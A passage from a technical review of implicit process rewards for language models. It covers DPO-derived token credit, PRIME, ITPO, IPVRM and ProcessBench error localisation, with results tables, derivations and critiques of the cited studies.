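| AutoPSV | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
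| Implicit, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Implicit, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |

The DPO version matched or beat Math-Shepherd in all nine settings, even though it required fewer resources. The evidence for the cross-entropy version is weaker. It led Math-Shepherd by only 0.6 points on average, and on the 70B model its accuracy fell from 70.6% with four candidates to 67.2% with 64. By itself, it also did worse than majority voting, which picks the most common answer, but it beat majority voting when Yuan and colleagues used its scores to weight the votes.

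Adding step labels did not help. Yuan and colleagues trained the DPO version further on Math-Shepherd's labels, and the average of its nine scores fell from 50.4% to 50.1%. They caution that these labels are noisy and that another algorithm might use them better.

### Dropping the reference model

Because the reference model must also run, best-of-N took 50% more total computation than with an explicit reward model when Mistral 7B wrote the solutions, but only 10% more when Llama 70B did. Yuan and colleagues therefore tried scoring steps with the trained model's log-probability alone. With 64 candidates, accuracy changed from 28.8% to 27.8% for Mistral 7B, from 57.0% to 57.6% for Llama 8B, and from 72.2% to 73.2% for Llama 70B. When they also removed the reference model from training, average accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 50.4% originally.

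They justify this by treating the reference model as uniform, which makes its log-probability a constant that cancels. But the constant applies to each token, so it cancels only between steps of equal length. Their other explanation is more convincing. Log ratios give little credit to good steps that were already likely under the reference model, and plain log-probabilities don't have this problem.

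In a control from the same experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no reward training, averaged 45.8% when its own log-probabilities were used to select solutions. Its improvement over a single sample was about 60% as large as the DPO version's. Much of the selection ability was therefore already present in the starting model's likelihoods.

The trained models were also poor at solving the problems themselves. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 45.2% correctly before training, 28.6% after cross-entropy training and 25.8% after DPO. The KTO version, the worst selector, was the only one that improved, to 46.6%. An ideal implicit model would get every answer right, so cross-entropy and DPO, the two best-known losses, moved the model further from that ideal. If these accuracies are close to what sampling would give, DPO made wrong solutions as a group about 35% more likely and correct ones 43% less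 likely. DPO probably lowered the probability of the wrong solutions in the training data, with much of that probability moving to other wrong text. The model can still rank ordinary solutions well if such text is rare among the candidates. But the proposition averages over all continuations, so this text also affects the value that each prefix sum represents.

### PRIME: updating the scores during training

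A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes and starts to produce unfamiliar text. Outcome labels make it possible to keep the reward model current with little extra work, because reinforcement learning on math and code already checks every answer. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) build their method PRIME on this idea in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*.

The policy, the implicit reward model $\pi_\phi$ and the reference model all start as copies of the same fine-tuned model, so every token reward is initially zero. In each round, the policy generates four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks them. PRIME discards problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy. It then computes the implicit token rewards, updates $\pi_\phi$ on the new outcome labels with cross-entropy, and updates the policy with PPO's clipped loss, while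 the reference model stays fixed.

For token $t$ of solution $i$, one of $K$ solutions to the same problem, the advantage is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s=t}^{T_i} \gamma^{s-t}\Big[\rho_\phi(y_s^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\bar\rho_\phi(y^j)\Big] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_o(y^j).$$

Here $\rho_\phi$ is the implicit token reward, $\bar\rho_\phi(y^j)$ is its average over the tokens of another solution, $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $r_o$ is the checked outcome. The last two terms alone give RLOO, the outcome-only baseline, which compares each solution with the other solutions to the same problem. The subtraction inside the brackets applies to every remaining token. As a side effect, each additional token adds a small bonus if the other solutions have a negative average token reward.

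The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 math model. After 240 steps, its average accuracy on seven math and coding benchmarks was 36.9% with RLOO and 41.0% with PRIME, up from 28.8% before reinforcement learning. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took about 28% longer, so training was roughly twice as fast overall. The size of the gain depended on the algorithm:

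| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME's token rewards |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |

PRIME also compares well with VinePPO, which measures credit directly by sampling continuations from intermediate steps to estimate their value. In a smaller experiment with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, PRIME reached 18.8% on competition math after 1.2 hours, while VinePPO reached 18.4% after 13.9 hours.

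### Which parts of PRIME matter

The implicit reward model worked better when it was updated during reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues trained one in advance on 500,000 additional solutions. When they held it fixed, its ability to tell correct from incorrect solutions started high but declined during reinforcement learning. Updating it online reversed the decline and improved the policy. Starting from the untrained copy worked even better, perhaps because that copy learns only from the policy's own solutions.

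Several other choices made little difference. Replacing cross-entropy with the DPO loss changed average accuracy from 32.3% to 32.4%. Reward models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% with the same 7-billion-parameter policy. Using the latest policy instead of the original one as the reference model gave similar training rewards.

A further ablation bears on whether the token credits themselves help. Cui and colleagues used the same log ratios in two ways, without discounting. In one run, the prefix sum served as a value, a prediction to subtract from the outcome. In the other, the token rewards from the current token onward were added to the outcome. Those rewards sum to $r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1}$, so the two advantages are

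$$A_t^{\text{value}} = r_o(y) - q_{t-1}, \qquad A_t^{\text{reward}} = r_o(y) + r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1}.$$

The value and reward versions differ only by $r_\phi(y)$, a score for the whole response that is the same for every token. Plain REINFORCE scored 36.0%, the value version 36.6% and the reward version 37.8%. Both versions use identical token-level information, so the reward version's additional gain came from the whole-response score. Cui and colleagues instead conclude that implicit models work better as rewards than as values.

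Subtracting $q_{t-1}$ doesn't change the average policy-gradient update, because $q_{t-1}$ depends only on the prefix. Ignoring PPO's clipping, the reward version therefore trains the policy on $r_o(y) + r_\phi(y)$, and how the reward is split among tokens affects only the noise in the updates. The extra score $r_\phi(y)$ may help by distinguishing between solutions with the same outcome, such as a correct solution that resembles other correct ones and one reached by luck.

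Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged only if the potential is zero at complete responses, as in RS-PPO. PRIME's potential ends at $r_\phi(y)$ instead, so whether PRIME preserves the optimal policy depends on the reward model agreeing with the checker about which responses are best. This qualifies the claim by Cui and colleagues that PRIME leaves the optimal policy unchanged because it is a form of potential-based shaping. *rePIRL* (2026) points out that PRIME's derivation assumes the final reward equals the log ratio, so that the reward splits exactly into changes in value.

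### Adding up rewards over a turn

In a conversation, each of the assistant's turns is a natural unit of credit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train an implicit reward model on the outcome of whole conversations and add up its token rewards within each turn. They developed this method, ITPO, because the token rewards were unstable. In one math tutoring conversation, the assistant's first turn had the highest sum from about the 20th update onward, while the rewards for individual words such as "with" and "please" kept rising and falling.

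To check this more broadly, they scored a fixed set of 400 conversations throughout training and compared each ranking with the average over the last 70 steps. The ranking of turns settled quickly, but the ranking of tokens took much longer.

Summing token rewards over a turn reduces the relative error because independent errors partly cancel. If each of 100 tokens has a true reward of 0.01 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error on one token is five times its true reward. The true rewards sum to 1, while the standard deviation of the summed error is only 0.5. Summing also removes some of the ambiguity that outcome labels leave, because the values of the prefixes inside the turn cancel and only the values at its two ends affect the total.

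The ambiguity at those ends remains, and errors that tokens share do not cancel. If the model slightly overrates a style, the error grows with the length of a turn in that style. Summing also gives the same credit to a good question and a false statement in the same turn. A ranking that settles early may still be wrong, because the test compares the model only with its own later scores.

Wang and colleagues asked three experts to choose the best and worst turn in 32 conversations. ITPO agreed with 47 of the 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance and 58 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. This is good evidence that ITPO's turn scores contain information about quality. Comparing them with a simple rule based on a turn's length or position would show how much of the agreement depends on a learned score.

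A second version, Norm-ITPO, uses the turn sums $R_k$ only to divide up the actual outcome $R$:

$$\tilde R_k = R \cdot \frac{e^{R_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\eta}}.$$

With $\eta = 0.4$, turn sums of 0.4, 0 and 0 divide an outcome of 1 into shares of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The shares always add up to the outcome, which avoids PRIME's second reward for the whole response. However, every turn in a successful conversation, even a harmful one, receives a positive reward, and all the turns in a conversation with an outcome of 0 receive the same reward.

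The experiments trained Qwen2.5 3B on three tasks, with a larger model playing the user. These are the results with RLOO, where BLEU measures overlap with a target document:

| How the outcome is credited | Tutoring accuracy | Writing, BLEU | Medical diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward for the whole conversation | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random shares for each turn | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
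| PRIME, token by token | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Norm-ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Norm-ITPO beat random shares by 2.5 to 7.0 points, which suggests that it matters which turns receive the credit. Equal shares would be a stricter control, since random shares add noise. Plain ITPO did not improve tutoring accuracy over a single reward for the whole conversation, so the benefit of summing alone depended on the task.

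ITPO also relies more on the individual credits than PRIME does. With RLOO, a turn's advantage depends on its own reward, not on those of later turns. The result that shaping preserves the optimal policy therefore doesn't apply, and dividing credit wrongly between turns can change what the policy learns.

### Agents that act in an environment

Other researchers have applied implicit rewards to agents that use tools or navigate websites, where each step is a complete action. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains the reward model with a DPO loss on pairs of complete attempts at the same task, using the previous policy as the reference. It notes that PRIME needs binary outcomes, whereas pairs only require knowing which attempt went better. *AgentRM* (2025) samples 16 attempts per task and fits the log ratio to the environment's progress score by squared error.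 This can use partial success, but it doesn't cancel the prompt's constant as comparing two attempts would. If half the attempts score 1 and half score 0, no pair of language models can match both scores exactly, because one model can't give some attempts a higher probability than the other model does without giving other attempts a lower one.

*RSPO* (2026) warns that methods with dense process rewards, including PRIME, can give agents rewards that are inconsistent with the outcome. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that, for agents, randomness in the environment also causes error because it breaks the cancellation of values described earlier.

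Conversations have the same problem. Suppose an assistant asks a question, and the user's reply happens to contain a missing detail that raises the chance of success from 30% to 80%. The log ratio covers only the assistant's tokens, so the prefix sum doesn't change during the reply. Yuan and colleagues' identity still holds if the average includes the user's possible replies. But the total log ratio has no term for the reply, so a model trained to match the outcome may credit whatever the assistant wrote before or after it.

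## Do the implicit token rewards find the errors in a response?

Implicit token rewards find some errors, but not reliably. The evidence about individual tokens comes mainly from a few examples. In tests on math solutions where experts had marked the first wrong step, DPO's log ratios did better than random guessing but far worse than the best models trained on labelled steps.

### Two false details in a Reddit summary

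The claim that DPO learns token-level credit started with an example from Rafailov and colleagues, who compared a correct summary of a post about a job offer with an edited copy. The post's author had asked for a salary between 38k and 45k and was offered 38k for an entry-level job. The edited copy changed the offer to 250k and the job to a "management position". The researchers scored every token of both summaries with a DPO-trained Pythia 2.8B, using the model before DPO as the reference, and coloured the tokens by implicit reward.

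They report that the model identified both errors and gave the remaining tokens about the same rewards as before. They were most interested that it identified the second error in a text that already contained the first, which they took as a sign that DPO might combine lessons from separate training examples.

The meaning of the colours is unclear. According to the caption, "darker is higher", so a penalized error should look paler than the words around it. But the caption also describes the errors as highlighted, which would suit darker tokens better. The discussion gives no reward values that would settle the matter.

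An appendix adds two similar examples, in which the planted errors are a "busted knee" in a summary about running and an "iPhone" in one about cameras. Rafailov and colleagues call their observations qualitative and ask for a larger study.

The planted details are improbable as well as false, so their low rewards may reflect only their improbability. Suppose DPO had only sharpened the reference model by raising every probability to the power 1.5 and rescaling. If the reference model gave "38" a probability of 0.9, "250" a probability of 0.001 and a third token the rest, the log ratios would be 0.07 for "38" and −3.33 for "250". The false salary would stand out even though training had taught the model nothing about errors. Inserting true but unexpected details would help separate the two explanations.

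### Nearly uniform rewards

A less favourable example for DPO comes from *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which plots token rewards for two answers to a question about sorting five numbers. DPO's rewards were nearly uniform. They were low for several wrong tokens in the rejected answer, including "13", but did not reflect subtler differences between the answers.

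Jiang and colleagues blame the training pairs. The two responses in a pair usually come from separate attempts, so they differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality. Their method, DPO-BMC, asks a language model to edit the rejected response, using the preferred one as a guide. The edited version becomes the new preferred response, and most of the remaining differences should matter. DPO-BMC then gives each differing token the weight

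$$1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)},\, \delta\right),$$

while all other tokens keep a weight of 1. With $\delta = 3$, which worked best, a differing token gets a weight of 3 if the policy gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4 if the probability is 0.1.

On Llama 3 8B, DPO-BMC raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.0% with DPO to 22.4%. Ordinary DPO on the edited pairs reached 20.6%, while the new weights on the original pairs reached only 17.7%, so most of the gain came from pairs that isolate the errors. The evidence that DPO-BMC assigns token credit better is weaker, because it comes from the same pair of answers, where DPO-BMC gave more reward to "descending order". On held-out pairs, its whole-response reward was higher for the preferred response 73.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for DPO.

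Jiang and colleagues also noticed that the policy tended to give a low probability to the first token of a wrong passage and much higher probabilities to the tokens that followed. Once a wrong phrase has started, the rest of it follows naturally. A detector based on token probabilities may therefore catch where an error starts but not how far it extends.

### Correct code after a mistake

An early mistake also affects the credit of everything after it, because DPO treats the whole response as rejected. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, consider two programs with the same beginning and the same ending but different code in the middle. The shared beginning cancels from DPO's margin. Writing $\rho(\cdot)$ for the total implicit reward of a passage, what remains is

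$$u = \big[\rho(\text{mid}_w) - \rho(\text{mid}_l)\big] + \big[\rho(\text{end} \mid \text{mid}_w) - \rho(\text{end} \mid \text{mid}_l)\big].$$

Training can increase the second bracket by making the ending less likely after the wrong middle. Ren and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the difference between the areas of two squares and checks whether it is prime. The rejected version gets the area wrong on one line, but the next line returns the result exactly as the correct program does. They argue that DPO gives this correct line a negative reward.

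Whether that reward is a mistake depends on what it should measure. The return line is good code, but writing it gives up the last chance to fix the area. An exact advantage would be negative if the reference model sometimes repaired such errors at that point, and close to zero if it never did. But a penalty on the return line points someone looking for the bug to the wrong place.

Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by showing the model the beginning and the ending, asking it to fill in the middle, and applying the DPO loss only to the middle. When they included the ending in the loss for a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, accuracy on LiveCodeBench, the benchmark they consider hardest, fell from 10.8% to 8.2%. Six other scores fell by less than a point, and the HumanEval score rose by 1.8 points. These experiments compare trained models without measuring token rewards, so they support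 the argument only indirectly.

### How ProcessBench measures error localization

Planted errors may be easier to detect than models' own errors. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to math problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or declared every step correct. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed, which excluded about 30%. They ignored later errors because it is often unclear how to judge a step that follows correctly from a false result.

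To test a reward model, researchers choose a threshold and flag the first step that scores below it. Let $a$ be the share of faulty solutions in which this finds exactly the right step, and $b$ the share of correct solutions in which it flags nothing. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ is 40% and $b$ is 60%, F1 is 48. A model that never flags a step scores 0. For solutions of eight steps, flagging steps at random can score at most about 14. Errors tend to occur early, so always guessing an early step would probably score higher and be a useful baseline.

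In ProcessBench, 521 of the 2,221 faulty solutions still reach the right answer. Among the hardest problems, 51.8% of the solutions with a correct answer contain an error, compared with 3.5% among grade-school problems. A model that learns only from final answers would count all of these faulty solutions as successes.

### Learning a score for every prefix

Gao and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to a mismatch between training and use. Training constrains only the total log ratio of a finished solution, but error detection uses parts of that total. A model can therefore rank finished solutions well and still give a wrong step a high score.

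Their alternative, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), appeared at ICML 2026. It still uses log ratios but trains the score of every prefix. Let $q_t$ be the prefix sum after $t$ tokens, $v_t = q_t/t$ its average per token, and $l$ the outcome label. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPVRM}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(l \log\sigma(v_t - m) + (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(v_t+m)\big)\Big)\right].$$

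The main experiments use a margin $m$ of 5, which pushes the scores of prefixes from successful solutions above 5 and those from failed solutions below −5.

Each prefix's label records whether one continuation of it succeeded, so giving every prefix in a solution the same label doesn't assume that every step in a successful solution is correct. If the model finishes correctly from a prefix 30% of the time, about 30% of that prefix's labels will be 1, and without a margin the loss would be lowest at $\sigma(v_t) = 0.3$. Long prefixes almost never recur, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. The scores are not calibrated probabilities, because training uses a margin and equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

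Gao and colleagues tested this on four models that they had first fine-tuned to write structured reasoning. They sampled five solutions to each problem and trained the reward models on one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. One baseline was Q-RM, an explicit reward model that scores tokens and learns from pairs. Each cell in the table gives the average F1 on ProcessBench, followed by the average accuracy of best-of-N selection on two sets of math problems:

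| Base model | DPO | Implicit process reward model | Q-RM | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.8, 26.3 | 25.4, 25.1 | 38.2, 27.1 | 39.1, 28.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4, 46.7 | 42.2, 46.7 | 45.3, 47.3 | 45.6, 46.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5, 7.7 | 27.9, 8.4 | 27.3, 8.3 | 34.0, 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9, 19.9 | 30.0, 20.3 | 37.7, 19.7 | 38.3, 20.7 |

How well a method selects good solutions is a poor guide to how well it finds errors. On Qwen3 0.6B, IPVRM led DPO by 11.3 points of F1 but only 1.8 points of selection accuracy. On Qwen3 8B, its F1 lead shrank to 3.2 points, and the two methods had almost identical selection accuracy. The F1 lead may have shrunk because a larger model can learn sensible step scores from totals alone, but it was almost the same on the two Llama models, at 6.5 and 6.4 points.

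EndoRM, a method that takes token rewards from a language model's own logits, outscored DPO on the smallest models. Gao and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuned models without any reward training, and it scored 30.6 on Qwen3 0.6B and 30.2 on Llama 3.2 1B. On Qwen3 8B it scored 30.8, far below DPO's 42.4.

Finding errors and ranking finished solutions also benefit from different training. When Gao and colleagues gave more weight to early prefixes on Qwen3 0.6B, F1 rose from 39.1 to 40.1, but average selection accuracy on MATH-500, one of the two problem sets, fell from 45.2% to 43.1%. Giving more weight to late prefixes lowered F1 to 37.2 and raised selection accuracy to 46.5%.

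### Scoring the step or the whole prefix

The F1 scores in the table use step-wise scoring, which adds up the token rewards within each step. Earlier work used prefix-wise scoring, which adds up all the token rewards from the start of the response to the end of the step. Suppose three steps have totals of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2, and the third is wrong. With a threshold of zero, step-wise scoring would catch the error, but prefix-wise scoring would miss it because the sum after the third step is still 0.3.

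On Qwen3 0.6B, step-wise scoring raised F1 from 23.2 to 27.8 for DPO, from 23.8 to 25.4 for the implicit process reward model and from 32.1 to 39.1 for IPVRM. The IPVRM result does not fit easily with Gao and colleagues' diagnosis. IPVRM's loss trains prefix scores, so a match between training and use should favour prefix-wise scoring, but IPVRM gained the most from step-wise scoring, which its loss does not train directly.

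Dividing by length in the loss also complicates the meaning of a step's score. If a step begins after $t_0$ tokens and ends after $t_1$, its score is

$$q_{t_1} - q_{t_0} = t_1 v_{t_1} - t_0 v_{t_0}.$$

Suppose a 50-token step begins after 200 tokens, when $v$ is 2. If $v$ falls to 1.8, the prefix sum rises from 400 to 450 and the step looks good. If $v$ falls to 1.5, the sum drops to 375 and the step looks bad, although the solution still looks likely to succeed. The step score therefore depends on both how promising the solution is and how much the step changed that. Gao and colleagues likewise caution that the step score is not a difference between probabilities.

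For DPO, zero is not a natural threshold either. The average implicit reward over next tokens drawn from the reference model is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, as in the derivation of TDPO, so this average is negative wherever the trained and reference models differ. A long, correct step in ordinary wording can get a low total score because it has many tokens.

### The effect of a new text format

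Differences in the source and format of the solutions may also help explain the contrast between selection and error localization. For best-of-N, the fine-tuned models wrote the candidates in the same format as the reward models' training data, which divides reasoning into labelled actions such as "ASSESS", "ADVANCE" and "VERIFY". ProcessBench solutions come from other models, and Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide them into ordinary paragraphs.

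The two tests thus differ in the format and source of the text as well as in the task. DPO may do poorly on ProcessBench because its step credits are wrong, or because it has learned to recognize success only in the tagged format. Gao and colleagues treat ProcessBench as a test under changed format and conclude that training on totals can overfit to the structure of the training solutions. IPVRM was tested under the same change and did better, so training on every prefix seems to help. But the experiment can't show how well DPO would locate errors in familiar text, because that would require expert labels on solutions in the tagged format.

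### Comparison with models trained on step labels

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) makes a comparison in which the format changes less. Its implicit models use Llama 3.1 8B and data from Yuan and colleagues, who sampled solutions from the instruction-tuned version of that model. Nikulkov's own method, temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM), trains an explicit reward model whose output at each token should predict its final score. It adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss, one for differences between each output and the final one, and one for jumps between the outputs at neighbouring tokens.

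For these models, Nikulkov chose the scoring rule and threshold that worked best on the grade-school part of ProcessBench, GSM8K. The other three parts are therefore a fairer test, and the table averages them separately:

| Model | Training labels | GSM8K | Other three parts | All four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, DPO | Final answers | 72.1 | 33.6 | 43.2 |
| Implicit, DPO, no reference model | Final answers | 57.7 | 37.8 | 42.8 |
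| Implicit, cross-entropy | Final answers | 67.6 | 34.5 | 42.8 |
| TCRM | Final answers | 68.9 | 36.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human labels for steps | 68.2 | 52.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Labels for steps | 87.3 | 75.3 | 78.3 |

TCRM has the highest overall score among the models trained on final answers, but it leads DPO by only 1.7 points. The DPO version without a reference model scores highest of these models on the three harder parts. Comparing the trained model with a reference model did not help find errors, at least on difficult problems.

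The best models trained on step labels score far higher than the implicit models. Part of their advantage may come from starting with Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and the largest has nine times as many parameters as the implicit models. However, two models trained on automatically estimated step labels scored 28.4 and 26.6, well below the implicit models.

Nikulkov also found that DPO's prefix sums carry information well before the end of a response. After training on general preference pairs, comparing the sums over the first half of each response identified the preferred one 74% to 80% of the time, depending on the base model, compared with 78% to 84% for complete responses. An ordinary explicit reward model was right only 48% to 60% of the time at the halfway point, because its training ignores intermediate outputs. The information in the prefix sums need not come from finding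 errors, though, since a difference in style would also be visible in the first half.

### Do better step scores train better policies?

Gao and colleagues then used their scores in reinforcement learning. They combined them with checked final answers in GRPO, which compares each solution's reward with those of other solutions to the same problem. They also introduced distribution-level reinforcement learning (DistRL). Besides the token that the policy wrote, DistRL updates other tokens to which the policy gave a probability of at least 0.1. The log ratio supplies a score for each of them, so no further sampling is necessary. The figures are average accuracies on five sets of math problems:

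| Training method | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final answers only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| GRPO with DPO scores | 14.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| REINFORCE with Q-RM | 13.7 | 33.4 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| GRPO with IPVRM | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| DistRL with IPVRM | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

IPVRM improved on final answers alone for every model, although by only 0.1 points on Llama 3.2 3B without DistRL. DPO's scores helped in two cases and hurt in two. However, how well a method located errors was not enough to predict how useful it would be in training. Q-RM almost matched IPVRM's F1 on both Qwen models, but the policies trained with Q-RM were about 3 points less accurate. The training algorithms also differed, and Gao and colleagues updated IPVRM but not Q-RM as the policy changed.

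Those updates account for much of IPVRM's advantage. As the policy improves, most solutions to easy problems are correct and most solutions to hard ones are wrong, which makes the training labels very uneven. Gao and colleagues adjust the decision boundary to each problem's success rate and give more weight to the rarer outcome. With DistRL on Qwen3 0.6B, the implicit process reward model reached 14.7% and IPVRM 15.4% without this balancing. Balancing raised IPVRM to 16.7%, so it accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the published results of 14.7% and 16.7%. Gao and colleagues did not report a result for the implicit process reward model with balancing.

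They also conclude that DistRL brings limited gains when the reward model is unreliable, but their results do not clearly support this. On Qwen3 0.6B, DistRL added 1.4 points with the implicit process reward model, 0.4 with IPVRM and 0.1 with DPO.

DistRL depends on the scores of single tokens. ProcessBench cannot test these scores because its annotators marked only steps. To test them, Gao and colleagues cut the 0.6B model's solutions at random points and took the five most likely next tokens at each. The model finished the solution once from each token, giving 2,500 continuations. IPVRM's prefix value was moderately informative, ranking a successful continuation above a failed one about 64% of the time. The change in value from adding the single token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success.

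With 2,500 continuations, that correlation is indistinguishable from zero, but even perfect token scores would correlate only weakly with success in this test. If the choice of token typically moved the chance of success by 5 percentage points around an average of 50%, the highest possible correlation would be about 0.1, because each token has only one continuation, which either succeeds or fails. Running many continuations from each token would give a much clearer answer.

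## Do log ratios between other pairs of checkpoints work as step scores?

Log ratios between a model's final checkpoint and an earlier one can help to choose among several attempts at the same task, but there is less evidence that they show which step helped or hurt. The central identity requires only that the policy be optimal for some reward with a penalty for moving away from its reference model, and ordinary reinforcement learning often uses such an objective. Oh, Li and colleagues therefore use published checkpoints for both models in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, without training a reward model.

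Feng and colleagues call the resulting score progress advantage. For each token, it is the log ratio between the final model and its reference, without the factor $\beta$. Leaving out $\beta$ doesn't affect rankings, because $\beta$ would multiply every score by the same number. But they point out that nobody can recover $\beta$ from the two checkpoints, so a threshold chosen for one pair of models may not suit another.

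The score is meant for agents, which call tools and talk to users over many steps. A step is everything the agent writes before the next reply from a tool or user. Sampling continuations from each step is often impossible, because an agent can't take back an email or restore a deleted file to try again. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* trains a separate model on the task to get its step scores, which progress advantage doesn't require.

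### When the next state is random

After an agent finishes a step, a tool or user adds text that the agent did not write, and the same action can lead to different replies. The value of the next state $s'$ must therefore be averaged over the possible replies. Leaving the reference term out of the Q-function, the Bellman equation becomes

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big].$$

The best policy at each prefix is still proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q^*/\beta}$, a form that *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives for general decision processes. Taking logarithms gives

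$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s).$$

The log ratio times $\beta$ is still exactly the advantage. But the total no longer gives the reward of the whole attempt up to a constant, because the values don't fully cancel:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(x) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_t \Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\Big).$$

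The last sum is luck, or how much better or worse the replies were than expected. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) had already derived this decomposition for models that use tools. It states that, with a probability of at least 0.9, the luck term is no larger than four times the square root of the summed variances. If each of five replies changes the value with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total luck has a standard deviation of 0.22 and the bound is 0.89. The paper trains models that run code, and the code determines the output, so the luck term is zero and DPO's loss remains valid.

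For example, suppose an agent can call tool A, which works 80% of the time, or tool B, which works 20% of the time. The reference model picks each half the time, a working tool earns a reward of 1, and $\beta = 1$. The soft value at the start is 0.544, so calling A scores 0.256 and calling B scores −0.344. An attempt that calls A and fails therefore ranks above one that calls B and succeeds, which is correct for judging the agent's decisions but not for picking the attempt that worked.

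Oh and colleagues describe the advantage as a comparison with the policy's average action. But the optimal policy's own tokens have a positive average score, so a score of zero doesn't separate good tokens from bad ones. Adding up the scores also tends to favour long attempts, which averaging over tokens is one way to avoid.

### Is the policy close enough to optimal?

Every policy is optimal for some reward, so progress advantage measures progress on a task only if the final model is close to optimal for success on that task. The reference must also be the model that the final model was penalized for diverging from during training. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that near-optimality is hard to test because developers rarely publish their full training settings.

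Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) checked this indirectly in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. An optimal policy shifts probability towards actions with higher Q-values, so its average Q-value should be at least as high as the reference model's in every state. They sampled 16 actions per state from Qwen3 4B before and after reinforcement learning, using the same states for both models. The trained model did better in only 42.8% of states on FrozenLake, a grid game for which they could compute exact action values, and in 46.8% on a coding task scored by unit tests.

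The trained model's advantage appeared after mistakes. After an inserted wrong action, the model chose the better next step in 65.7% of FrozenLake states and 67.3% of coding states. Training improved recovery from mistakes more than ordinary decisions, so a positive log ratio on an ordinary step may be weak evidence of that step's quality. The comparison only approximates soft optimality, because the FrozenLake values leave out the penalty and discount later rewards, and the unit tests check only the current code.

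The same study added up log ratios over successful attempts at command-line tasks. The total was about 228 for the trained model's attempts and 26 for the base model's. Both groups had succeeded, so a high total can reflect which model wrote the text as well as how good the text is.

### What the reference checkpoint leaves in the ratio

The reference for the Gemma 4 and Qwen models is the pretrained base model. Only for Olmo 3 do Oh and colleagues use a later checkpoint, taken after DPO. If a developer first fine-tunes the base model on example responses and then applies reinforcement learning, the log ratio against the base model combines two changes:

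$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{tuned}}} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}.$$

If reinforcement learning penalized departures from the fine-tuned model, only the first term estimates the advantage. The second term also reflects whatever the fine-tuning examples taught, such as the format of a tool call.

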